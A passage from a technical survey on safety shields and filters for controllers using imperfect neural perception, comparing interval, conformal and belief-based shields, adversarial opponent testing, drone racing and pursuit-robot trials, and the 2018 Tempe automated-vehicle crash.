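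The trials compared the interval shield with simpler ones that apply the same threshold test. One of these tracks a single belief, computed from the estimated percept rates. Another tracks 500 sampled beliefs, which may not include the worst one. A third uses only the latest percept. Each shield completed 200 runs at each of nine thresholds between 0.5 and 0.95. The table shows the results with adversarial rates, at the threshold where each shield had the fewest failures.

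| Shield | TaxiNet: failed | Stuck | Safe | Obstacle: failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 27.0% | 34.5% | 38.5% | 7.5% | 78.5% | 14.0% |
| Sampled beliefs | 34.5% | 22.0% | 43.5% | 8.5% | 79.0% | 12.5% |
| Single belief | 37.5% | 14.0% | 48.5% | 12.0% | 56.5% | 31.5% |
| Latest percept only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 98.0% | 0% |

On TaxiNet, the interval shield failed 10.5 percentage points less often than the single-belief shield. With 200 runs per shield, the real difference could be from about 1 to 20 points. The interval shield also completed fewer runs safely, because it got stuck more than twice as often. Among the runs that did not get stuck, the failure rates were almost the same (41% and 44%). The interval shield seems to have prevented failures mainly by stopping runs early.

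Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that earlier shields compared each action with the safest one available. Such a shield always allows at least one action, but even the safest action may be very dangerous, so the shield cannot guarantee overall safety. A shield with a fixed safety threshold can give a guarantee, but it gets stuck when no action passes, which sometimes happens.

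How bad it is to get stuck depends on the system. A taxiing aircraft can stop and wait for a pilot, but an aircraft about to touch down cannot. With the adversarial rates on TaxiNet, the interval shield is the better choice only if getting stuck is less than about half as bad as failing. On Obstacle, the limit is about a fifth. In a game, the opponent could also try to create situations in which the shield blocks every action.

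With random rates, the interval shield did better. On TaxiNet, it failed in 25.5% of runs and got stuck in 21.5%, while the single-belief shield failed in 35.5% and got stuck in 15.5%, so the interval shield also had slightly more safe runs. On Obstacle, the interval shield failed in 5.5% of runs and got stuck in 80.5%, compared with 16% and 52.5% for the single-belief shield.

A designer who wants as many safe runs as possible would usually choose a lower threshold. With adversarial rates on TaxiNet, the single-belief shield then completes 60% of runs safely and the interval shield 55.5%. On Refuel, the shield that uses only the latest percept completes 98%, compared with 63.5% for the single-belief shield. On CartPole, the choice of shield hardly matters because the percept almost identifies the state. Every shield that could run failed in at most 3% of runs, and none got stuck.

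The lowest failure rates are probably somewhat too low, because the same runs were used to choose the threshold and to measure the result. With random rates on TaxiNet, the interval shield failed in 43.5% of runs at a threshold of 0.85, 25.5% at 0.90 and 34% at 0.95. These jumps suggest that the results depend partly on chance, so choosing the threshold with the lowest failure rate favours a lucky result.

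A TaxiNet experiment with new trials also weakens the case for the interval shield. Scarbro and Mangal varied the confidence level of the intervals and ran 200 trials for each setting. With adversarial rates, the lowest failure rates were 27.0% for the interval shield, 28.5% for sampled beliefs and 29.5% for a single belief. The single-belief shield got stuck in only 0.5% of these runs, against 19.5% for the interval shield. The interval shield's large advantage in the main trials may therefore depend on the details of the test.

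### How cautious the interval shield is

The shields performed much better in simulation than their guarantees. At a threshold of 0.95 with adversarial rates, 73% of TaxiNet runs and 92% of Obstacle runs avoided failure, compared with guarantees of 36% and 28%. The guarantee assumes the worst permitted risk at every step, which seldom occurs in practice. The measured percentages count stuck runs as avoiding failure, because a run that has stopped has not left the safe set.

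To see how much the simplified belief set adds to this caution, Scarbro and Mangal compared it with sampled beliefs on TaxiNet. For the average proposed action, the lowest probability of safety was about 5 percentage points lower in the simplified set than among the samples. The gap was about 6 points when the percept rates had to stay the same throughout a run, so guarding against changing rates adds little here. However, these figures are only estimates, and the samples can miss the worst beliefs.

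The calculation is also slow. On TaxiNet, one check takes 83 milliseconds with the interval shield, 21 with sampled beliefs and less than 0.01 with a single belief. The interval shield was too slow to run on CartPole or Refuel.

All the percept rates in these trials stay inside the shield's intervals. The trials therefore cover estimates that are off by a plausible amount, but not changes in conditions. The change from bright to dark images that Watson and colleagues measured would move many of TaxiNet's rates well outside intervals computed from only the bright or only the dark images. The interval shield also does not account for an opponent. Its update uses fixed transition probabilities, so in a game it would have to consider every move the opponent might make.

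### Shields that use less information

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that needs no percept rates. The shield tracks which states the system could be in, using only knowledge of which transitions and percepts are possible. It allows an action only if, whichever percept follows, the system can still avoid every bad state with certainty.

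Carr and colleagues proved that the shield avoids bad states even if every probability in the model is wrong, as long as the model includes every transition that can really happen. By the same reasoning, deployment shift preserves this guarantee unless it produces a percept in a state where that percept has zero probability in the model. Adding an opponent's possible moves to the model as transitions would extend the guarantee to any opponent.

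The support-based shield can, however, be extremely restrictive, because it treats a state with a probability of 0.49 the same as one with a probability of 0.0001. On TaxiNet, Scarbro and Mangal found no set of possible states from which the aircraft was certain to stay safe. With adversarial rates, the shield got stuck in 96.5% of runs and failed in the rest. On Obstacle, it got stuck in 98% of runs. It worked well on CartPole, where it never got stuck and failed in 1.5% of runs. On Refuel, the calculation could not finish because there were too many sets of possible states.

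The conformal shield of Scarbro and colleagues also works with a set of possible states, but it uses conformal prediction to build this set from the current image alone. The set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if the perfect-perception list permits it in every state in the set.

This probability holds only if the images in use are exchangeable with those used for calibration. Scarbro and colleagues collected their images by placing a simulated robot at random positions on a taxiway, but a shielded robot visits some positions more often than others, so the shield itself causes a control-based shift. They suggest collecting new images with the shield on and repeating the calibration, but leave this for future work. The guarantee they hope to prove this way would still cover only one action at a time and assume perfect perception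 afterwards.

They then calculated the probabilities of failing and getting stuck in runs of up to 30 steps. As they raised the coverage of the sets from 95% to 99.5%, failures became rarer, but the sets grew and the robot got stuck more often. 95% was the only coverage level at which the shield completed more runs than one that trusted the network's output.

Scarbro and Mangal compared this shield with their own, using the perception data from the simulated taxiway. The table shows the results with adversarial rates. Its first three rows are the settings with the fewest failures, and its last row is the conformal setting with the most safe runs.

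| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% coverage | 15.5% | 84.0% | 0.5% |
| Interval | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| Single belief | 56% | 3% | 41% |
| Conformal, 95% coverage | 74.5% | 0% | 25.5% |

The conformal shield either stops almost every run or lets most of them fail. It ignores earlier percepts, which could often rule out some of the states in its prediction set. The search for harmful rates did not target this shield, so the comparison may favor it. The comparison is also less precise than the reported 200 runs suggest, because the published error ranges for the interval and single-belief shields are consistent with 100 runs each.

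### Margins that widen on unfamiliar inputs

A shield could react to deployment shift if it detected that the network's input had become unusual. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) presents a safety filter that does this without new labelled data or advance information about the shift. The filter uses a control barrier function, whose value is negative in unsafe states and zero or more in safe ones. It changes the controller's command only as much as needed to limit how fast this value may fall as the system approaches danger. A wider error margin makes the limit stricter.

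The margin is an uncertainty score multiplied by a fixed ratio. To find the ratio, Yun and Azizan took labelled data from the training conditions and removed inputs with unusually high or low scores, since a score near zero would make the ratio very large. They then divided the network's error on each remaining input by that input's score and used the largest result.

The trials used two kinds of score. The first comes from a deep ensemble of five networks trained from different random starting points, and it measures how much their outputs differ. The second, SCOD, uses a single network and compares its sensitivity on the new input with its sensitivity on the training data.

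In the first test, a simulated racing car used a laser scanner to avoid an obstacle on the way to a goal. Its network had learned from small circular obstacles. Yun and Azizan then replaced these with much larger squares, triangles and stars, and ran 1,000 trials with each filter.

| Filter | Reached the goal | Stopped before it | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error margin | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
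| Margin from SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Margin from the ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

With circular obstacles, the car had always reached the goal when using the filter without a margin. Both margins prevented all collisions with the new shapes, but the ensemble's score rose so much that the car usually stopped. The result also depends on which inputs the designer removes before computing the ratio. When Yun and Azizan kept nearly all of them, the car reached the goal in only 28.3% of trials with the SCOD version.

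These margins do not reliably bound the error. The ranges calculated from SCOD's score contained the true distance to the obstacle in only 21% of time steps and the true angle in 54%. The car still avoided collisions because the wider margins made it more cautious.

In the second test, a simulated four-legged robot relied on a camera. Its network was trained on clear images of a sphere, but the robot now faced a cube in what looked like dense fog, and its controller steered it towards the obstacle. It collided in 97 of 100 trials without a margin and in none with either margin. No collisions in 100 trials is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

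There is no proof that the method is safe under deployment shift. It assumes that the uncertainty score rises when the network's errors grow, which it did in both tests. Both obstacles stood still, and neither test included an opponent, who could look for inputs that mislead the network without raising the score.

### Correcting percepts during operation

Miao and colleagues use a controller that acts on the most dangerous state that could have produced the network's output. They tested 54 scenarios for a simulated car with cruise control and lane keeping, one for each combination of three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering methods.

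With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54 scenarios. With the neural networks, it was safe only in the nine with clear skies, and the correction kept those nine safe. Each of the three steering methods accounted for 15 of the other 45 scenarios. The correction made the car safe in 6 of the 15 with one method, 12 with another and all 15 with the third. All three methods used the same networks, roads and weather. Control-based shift may explain the difference, since each method takes the car through different positions and the correction may be less accurate in some of them.

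The sets of possible states come from a second neural network whose weights are random, so running it repeatedly on the same perception output gives a range of states. Miao and colleagues trained it on about 5,000 pairs of outputs and true states from three hours of driving in 20 kinds of weather. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

The theorem guarantees safety only if the set always contains the true state. If each set independently had an 8.8% chance of missing it, 84% of runs with 20 readings would include at least one miss. The car often stayed safe despite such errors, but the theorem no longer applies once a miss occurs.

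The theorem also requires any action that is safe in one state to be safe in every less dangerous state. This makes sense for the distance to the car in front, because braking hard enough for the nearest possible position is also enough if that car is further away. The requirement is harder to meet for steering, because if the car could be near either edge of the lane, turning away from one edge may take it over the other.

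The method assumes that the designer can list the conditions that affect perception and collect data in them. It covers weather changes within the range of those conditions, but not conditions that the designer failed to consider. The car in front is ordinary traffic, and the method doesn't cover an opponent who tries to cause a crash.

### Filters that plan for deception

An opponent can also mislead a robot whose sensors work perfectly. In *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a vehicle can see a person crossing the road but doesn't know whether the person is on foot or riding a Segway, which can move much faster. Whether the person is on foot or on a Segway is a hidden part of the state, and the vehicle updates its belief about it from the person's movements. The errors here are wrong conclusions about the opponent, not wrong labels from an image-processing network.

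A filter that always prepares for every opponent type is safe but slow. Hu and colleagues let the filter ignore a type while its probability is below a threshold, such as 0.2, and include it again if the probability rises. They compute the filter by solving a zero-sum game whose state includes the vehicle's belief about the opponent's type. The opponent in this game can deceive the vehicle, for example by hiding its type until a crash is hard to avoid.

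The guarantee depends on what Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis, the assumption that the opponent never makes a move that only the types set aside could make. They tested what happens when this assumption is false, using a version of the game small enough to solve accurately on a grid. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of filter and opponent.

| Filter | Failures when the hypothesis holds | Failures when it does not | Average time to finish when it holds |
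|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares for every type | 0% | 0% | 6.3 s |
| Sets unlikely types aside and plans for deception | 0% | 3.3% | 4.7 s |
| Prepares only for the most likely type | 11% | 16.4% | 4.5 s |

In the second column, the opponent could also act like a type to which the vehicle gave a probability as low as 0.05. The filter that planned for deception then no longer had a perfect record, while the one that prepared for every type still did. Planning for deception allowed faster crossings but relied on a correct belief about the opponent's type.

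*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) studied a larger version in which the person may also be heading for any of nine goals. Its state has 18 dimensions, far too many for a grid, so neural networks approximate the solution. The opponent is another neural network, trained to cause failures, and it learned to keep the vehicle's belief split almost evenly between pedestrian and Segway.

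Against this opponent, the belief-space filter was safe in 94.3% of 1,000 trials, and the vehicle completed its task in 99.8%. A filter that did not use beliefs and guarded against every possible movement was safe in 77.7% and completed the task in 37.6%. In the small game, the filter that guarded against every type had never failed. The difference is probably due to approximation error, since a neural network's solution to a very demanding game can be badly wrong.

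Hu then ran 20,000 trials from random starting points that the filter rated as safe, and 438 ended in failure. In 475 trials, the person made a move that the filter had ruled out, and 338 of these (71%) failed, compared with about 0.5% of the other trials. A statistical bound based on the total number of failures gives a safety rate of at least 97.34%, with 99.999% confidence.

Most failures followed wrong conclusions about the person, so Hu trained a classifier to predict such errors from the starting situation. The vehicle uses the belief-space filter only if the classifier predicts no error. Otherwise it hands over to a human driver or a more cautious filter. The classifier rejects about 5% of starting situations. Of 20,000 new trials from accepted situations, 107 failed, and the certified safety rate rose to 99.21%.

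These rates assume that future encounters follow the same distribution as the trials. A change in where encounters begin, or in how people react to the vehicle, could invalidate them. They also apply to only one fixed opponent strategy. Hu trained that strategy to be as harmful as possible, but training does not guarantee that it is the best response, so a different opponent could cause more failures than the certificate allows.

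## Tests by opponents, on robots and on roads

A designer can test a guarantee by training an opponent to defeat the finished strategy while the real perception network supplies the percepts. Most of the shield trials had no opponent that could learn where perception is weak.

### Training an opponent against a frozen strategy

Once player 1's strategy stops changing, the opponent can treat it as part of the surroundings. Finding the best response is then a one-player problem, which the opponent can attack by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with rewards. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, turned this idea into a general test for two-player zero-sum games. For a strategy that acts on a neural network's percepts, the steps are:

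1. Freeze everything that influences player 1's actions: the network, the belief update, the repair for impossible percepts, the strategy and any shield.
2. Feed the network camera images or realistic simulated ones. Percepts drawn from the perception model would hide any mismatch.
3. Decide what the opponent can know and do. In a one-sided game it may know the true state and player 1's belief, but it can affect the sensors only through physically possible actions.
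4. Train the opponent to make player 1's payoff as low as possible.
5. Repeat the training with other settings and random starting points, and keep the most damaging opponent.
6. Measure player 1's average payoff against that opponent in new runs, because the runs that led to its selection may exaggerate its strength.
7. Repeat some of the runs on the real robot or vehicle.

In the guard game, an attacker who learns from experience would soon use only the right-hand door. If the guard then caught 60 of 100 attackers, the guard's true success rate against this attacker would be between about 50% and 70%, with 95% confidence. That would refute the guarantee of 90%. In a larger game, a more damaging opponent might exist, so the measured shortfall is only a lower bound on the strategy's weakness. The test does not measure regret, which also depends on what the best strategy could have secured.

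Playing against the opponent's own minimax strategy from the solved game is a much weaker test. In the guard's model, splitting attacks evenly between the doors is a minimax strategy for the attacker. The real guard would catch 75% of these attacks, so this test would show only half of the shortfall. Timbers and colleagues found a similar effect in Leduc poker, a very small version of poker. Against a badly trained agent, a nearly perfect equilibrium player won only 30% of what a best response could have won.

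### What to record

The most important number is player 1's payoff, compared with the value the solver computed. To find the cause of a shortfall, the tester can run the same trained opponent twice, once with percepts drawn from the perception model and once with percepts from the real network. Against the attacker at the right-hand door, the guard would catch 90% in the first case and 60% in the second, so the percepts account for the whole loss. A payoff below the computed guarantee in the first case would point to an error in the solver or in the model of how the state changes.

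For each state, the tester should also record how often the real percept differs from the predicted one. If the model allows several percepts in a state, the tester should instead compare their observed frequencies with the modelled ones. A log of percepts that are impossible under the model is also useful, because any one of them can make the belief update fail.

A third record shows which states the opponent steers the system towards. If a trained opponent kept a taxiing aircraft at the far left of the taxiway, where Boeing's images are scarce, the designer would know to collect more images there. After solving the game again with the new data, the designer has to train a new opponent, because the old one learned to exploit the previous strategy.

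Timbers and colleagues saw this kind of steering in the board game Go. They trained their own version of AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. An opponent learned to fill almost the whole board and then pass. AlphaZero's network rated the position as a certain win, so AlphaZero passed too and lost under the computer's scoring rules. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the win. Both players see the whole board in Go, so AlphaZero made an error of judgment rather than perception.

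### Failed searches and their cost

The same team's chess results show that failing to find an opponent that beats an agent does not prove the agent is unbeatable. Their opponent learned to beat an early version of an AlphaZero agent but not later versions. Timbers and colleagues believe that it never won a game against the later versions and so had no reward to learn from. Yet even the fully trained agent was far from unbeatable, since it could not beat Stockfish, a standard chess program, above level 5.

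A search can also find a weakness but underestimate how large it is. The trained opponent won 69% of what perfect play would have won against a poker player who always calls, and 99% against one who acts at random.

Trying many kinds of opponent reduces this risk. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports that attack settings that work well against one defended agent often fail against another. One of its tests used 432 versions of a single attack method, whereas earlier studies tried 30, 50 or 216. These attackers change the victim's observations directly, but the same lesson applies to opponents who move. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests an agent for the game Liar's Poker. It trains a separate opponent for each position at the table and also treats the result as a lower bound.

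The computation needed to find a best response depends heavily on the game. Timbers and colleagues used 68 TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, for a day in their large games. For Leduc poker, their method took 150 seconds, while an exact calculation took 30 millionths of a second. Exact calculation is therefore the better choice wherever the game is small enough.

Most robot training has to happen in simulation. In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained each new pursuer or evader for 50 million simulated time steps against a collection of frozen opponents. At 50 steps per second, that is more than 11 days of continuous flight. Their controllers receive positions, so the simulator does not need to produce camera images. A test with a real perception network would need those images, which would require much more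 computation per step.

Testers also have to choose the opponent's reward carefully if the game is not zero-sum. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) shows that an opponent whose only goal is to hurt the victim may ruin the game for both players. If no strategy could do well against that opponent, the test reveals nothing useful about the victim. For example, a simulated pedestrian might learn to run into the side of a stationary car. A tester can exclude such cases by limiting the opponent to moves that still allow a careful driver to avoid a collision.

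### Opponents that win through what the victim sees

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained opponents against players that were no longer learning, in simulated zero-sum sports. In one game, a humanoid robot tries to run past another to a finish line. An ordinary opponent blocked the runner in 47% of games. The trained adversary succeeded in 86%. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner reacted badly to what it observed.

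To check this explanation, Gleave and colleagues masked the runner's view of its opponent by replacing the opponent's observed position with a fixed, typical starting position. They left everything else unchanged.

| Opponent | Runner wins with normal view | Runner wins with masked view |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53% | 22% |
| Trained adversary | 14% | 99% |

Masking hurts the runner against an ordinary opponent, which physically gets in its way. But it eliminates almost all of the runner's losses to the adversary, so the adversary must have been winning by influencing what the runner observed. Strange behavior alone does not explain the adversary's wins, because opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of these games.

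Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of what the victims had needed, but the attack did not work everywhere. In a sumo game, where a player who falls over loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. This beat one victim in most games, but it won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, less often than ordinary opponents did. The attacks also worked much better on humanoids than on simpler four-legged robots, whose observations contain fewer numbers.

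Gleave and colleagues then gave a victim extra training against its adversary. The victim learned to cope with that adversary, but repeating the attack produced a new adversary that beat it. The new adversary physically got in the victim's way, so the extra training may have stopped the earlier method from working.

These victims learned by self-play, practising against earlier versions of their opponents. Nobody had solved the games, so the victims' strategies had no guarantee. The victims also received the exact positions of the opponent's joints, so their observations were correct and only their reactions were wrong. A correctly solved strategy would not have this weakness, because its guarantee covers every sequence of percepts that an opponent can produce in the modelled game. The perception network that supplies those percepts might still have it, since an opponent could search for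 postures that a pedestrian detector misreads, just as the adversary searched for postures that confused the runner.

*R2PS* (2025) comes closer to testing solved strategies. Its pursuers chase an evader on a graph, combining a strategy calculated for players who see everything with a belief about where the evader is. They succeed if one of them gets next to the evader within 128 steps. Against an evader that plays the calculated optimal strategy, the success rate rose steadily with the distance the pursuers could see, reaching 100% once they could see more than five steps away. The calculated capture distance is accurate under full information but too optimistic when the view is limited. The test covers missing information but not wrong labels.

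In some tests, the adversary sets the sensor errors directly. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), a controller steers the turbines of a wind farm to increase total power. It did very well with clean readings, but in four of the cases with trained adversaries, the farm produced hardly more power than one without steering. One of the training methods meant to fix this eventually made the controller lose its ability to operate with clean readings. An adversary with direct access to the sensors is stronger than one who can only move in front of them, so such a test may overstate the danger from a physical opponent.

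### Comparing simulation with hardware

A result from simulation is only useful if the simulated percepts resemble the real ones. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two quantities:

- perception gap = the average, over the states that occur in reality, of D(simulated observations, real observations);
- performance gap = |J in simulation − J in reality|.

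D is any measure of the difference between two distributions, such as total variation distance, and J is a strategy's expected total reward. The perception gap is an average mismatch, so an opponent can increase it by choosing states where the mismatch is larger. Likewise, a small performance gap against one opponent does not ensure a small gap against another.

The cleanest way to measure the effect of perception is to keep the same robot and site and change only the source of the percepts. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) describes such trials with a robot boat that collects floating bottles. In one run on the water with simulated perception, the boat collected five bottles in 134 seconds and travelled 73 metres. In a run with its real perception system, with five bottles in an area of the same size, it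 took 408 seconds and travelled 199 metres. This comparison rests on one run of each kind, and differences in the bottles' positions may explain part of the gap. Over five runs with real perception, the boat collected 35 of 40 bottles on its own. The task has no opponent, but a pursuit game could be tested the same way.

### Drone racing

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that raced against human champions. Swift is an example of fitting real perception errors into a simulator. The drone estimates its motion from a camera and an inertial sensor, but this estimate drifts at high speed, partly because of motion blur. A neural network finds the corners of the racing gates in the images, and a filter uses them to correct the drift. A second network turns the resulting position, speed and orientation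 into flight commands.

Kaufmann and colleagues first trained the second network in an idealised simulator. They then did the following:

1. They flew the drone around the real track for about 50 seconds, steering it with exact positions from a motion-capture system, while the onboard system recorded its own estimates.
2. They subtracted the true values from the estimates to get the perception errors.
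3. They fitted Gaussian processes to the errors. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, so it can produce new error histories that vary smoothly over time, as real drift does.
4. They added these simulated errors, and a similar correction for the drone's dynamics, to the simulator and continued training.

Unlike confusion matrices, the third step captures whether an error persists from one moment to the next. The data came from flights with exact positions, so the final controller might have reached different states and encountered different errors. Kaufmann and colleagues checked this by repeating the procedure with data from the new controller. In simulation, this changed lap times by only about 0.02 seconds.

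Another test compared Swift with a controller that follows a precomputed fastest path. With perfect perception and simple dynamics, that controller had the best lap time. With realistic perception errors, it could not complete a single lap, while Swift finished with slightly slower laps. The precomputed path was optimal only for a drone that knows exactly where it is. Even when the other controllers could use the same error model, only Swift completed the track reliably.

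In real races over three laps, Swift won 5 of 9 against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Overall, it won 15 of 25 races, or 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 79% if the races are independent. It also flew the fastest race, half a second ahead of the best human time. Of its ten losses, four came after it collided with the opponent, four after it collided with a gate, and two because it was slower.

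Swift has no information about its opponent and always flies for the best expected time, even with a safe lead, so it does not play a solved game. Its perception system also assumes that the track looks as it did in training, so a change in lighting can make it fail. Human pilots cope much better with such changes. Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots* summarises a comment by Guido de Croon, who adds wind, less clearly visible gates and other drones to these difficulties.

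Later tests do not always rely on onboard sensors alone. The drone in *FalconGym* (2025) flew through gates using images from its own camera, but a motion-capture system tracked its position, and the software used that position to decide which gate came next. The test therefore does not cover errors in recognising the right gate.

### Pursuit with real robots

Two recent drone studies test the strategy and the flight dynamics but leave out perception of the opponent. In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) flew a pursuer against an evader ten times. The pursuer kept the evader in its field of view 63.8% of the time in simulation and 64.1% in flight. With only ten flights, the true average could be anywhere from about 52% to 76%. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, and software calculated whether the evader would have been visible. The close match therefore supports the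 model of the drones' motion but is not evidence about camera errors. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues completed 42 flights with learned pursuers and evaders, and their controllers also received the opponent's position and velocity directly.

Outdoor trials can also leave out part of the problem. In *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two drones chase a third, detecting obstacles with their own laser scanners. The team had the pursuers share their positions by radio to keep errors in locating each other out of the test.

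Other trials use strategies from approximately solved games. *MADR* (2025) solves pursuit games with a neural network and tests the resulting strategies on small wheeled robots and drones. On the wheeled robots, its strategy captured the evader about as quickly as one calculated far more exactly. This comparison measures the solver's error, not the effect of perception errors.

In *Learning Vision-based Pursuit-Evasion Robot Policies*, Bajcsy, Loquercio and colleagues (2023) used a four-legged robot with a camera as the pursuer. An object detector estimated the evader's position, and a filter combined these estimates over time. The filter's prediction step left out the evader's own movement, but the controller learned to compensate for this error.

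Training took place in simulation, in two stages. A "teacher" strategy received the exact positions and the evader's future path, and a "student" strategy that received only the filtered estimates learned to imitate it. Bajcsy and colleagues tried three sources of training: an evader that moved at random, one that had learned to escape by reinforcement learning, and the solution of a zero-sum game in which both sides know the exact positions. The game solution was the worst teacher because its moves made sense only for a player with perfect information, so the student could not imitate them well.

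The real robot behaved in line with this. Students of the first two kinds turned to look for a hidden person and then ran to where the person was heading. The student of the game solution took long detours. In one trial, a person escaped a pursuer by deliberately staying outside its field of view. Bajcsy and colleagues describe these hardware results in words, without capture rates, so the size of the gap between simulation and reality is unknown. The trial shows what can happen if a designer solves a game with perfect perception and then gives the player a camera. It does not test a neuro-symbolic game, where the solver accounts for the limited percepts from the start.

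*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) modelled detector errors in more detail for a drone that intercepts other aircraft. The simulation included clusters of missed detections, position errors that last for about a second, and a delay between image and detection. The controller could intercept moving targets in real flights, but keeping them in view was difficult.

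### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had equipped the vehicle, a Volvo SUV, with an experimental driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed what the system had detected. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

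| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
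| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane |

The sensors tracked the pedestrian the whole time, but whenever her label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. The software never labeled her a "pedestrian", because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The effect was like restarting a belief after each surprising percept, although here the pedestrian caused the changes of label by accident.

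The lost history mattered because the SUV had little time to stop. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s², with the braking force building up gradually. Within these limits, stopping from the SUV's speed of about 72 km/h takes about 42 metres, ignoring delays. The SUV was still roughly 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction at that moment might have been just early enough for it to stop. The system recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late. It then delayed braking for another second, as designed, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The SUV hit the pedestrian at about 63 km/h.

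Faulty perception was only one of several causes. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator looking at a phone instead of watching the road. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it criticised the company's safety culture.

The crash shows how changing percepts can make a real vehicle respond wrongly, but it does not test a solved game strategy, because the vehicle was not following one and the pedestrian was not trying to cause a collision. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when the label changes, and to brake as hard as the system's limits allow when it can no longer avoid a crash.
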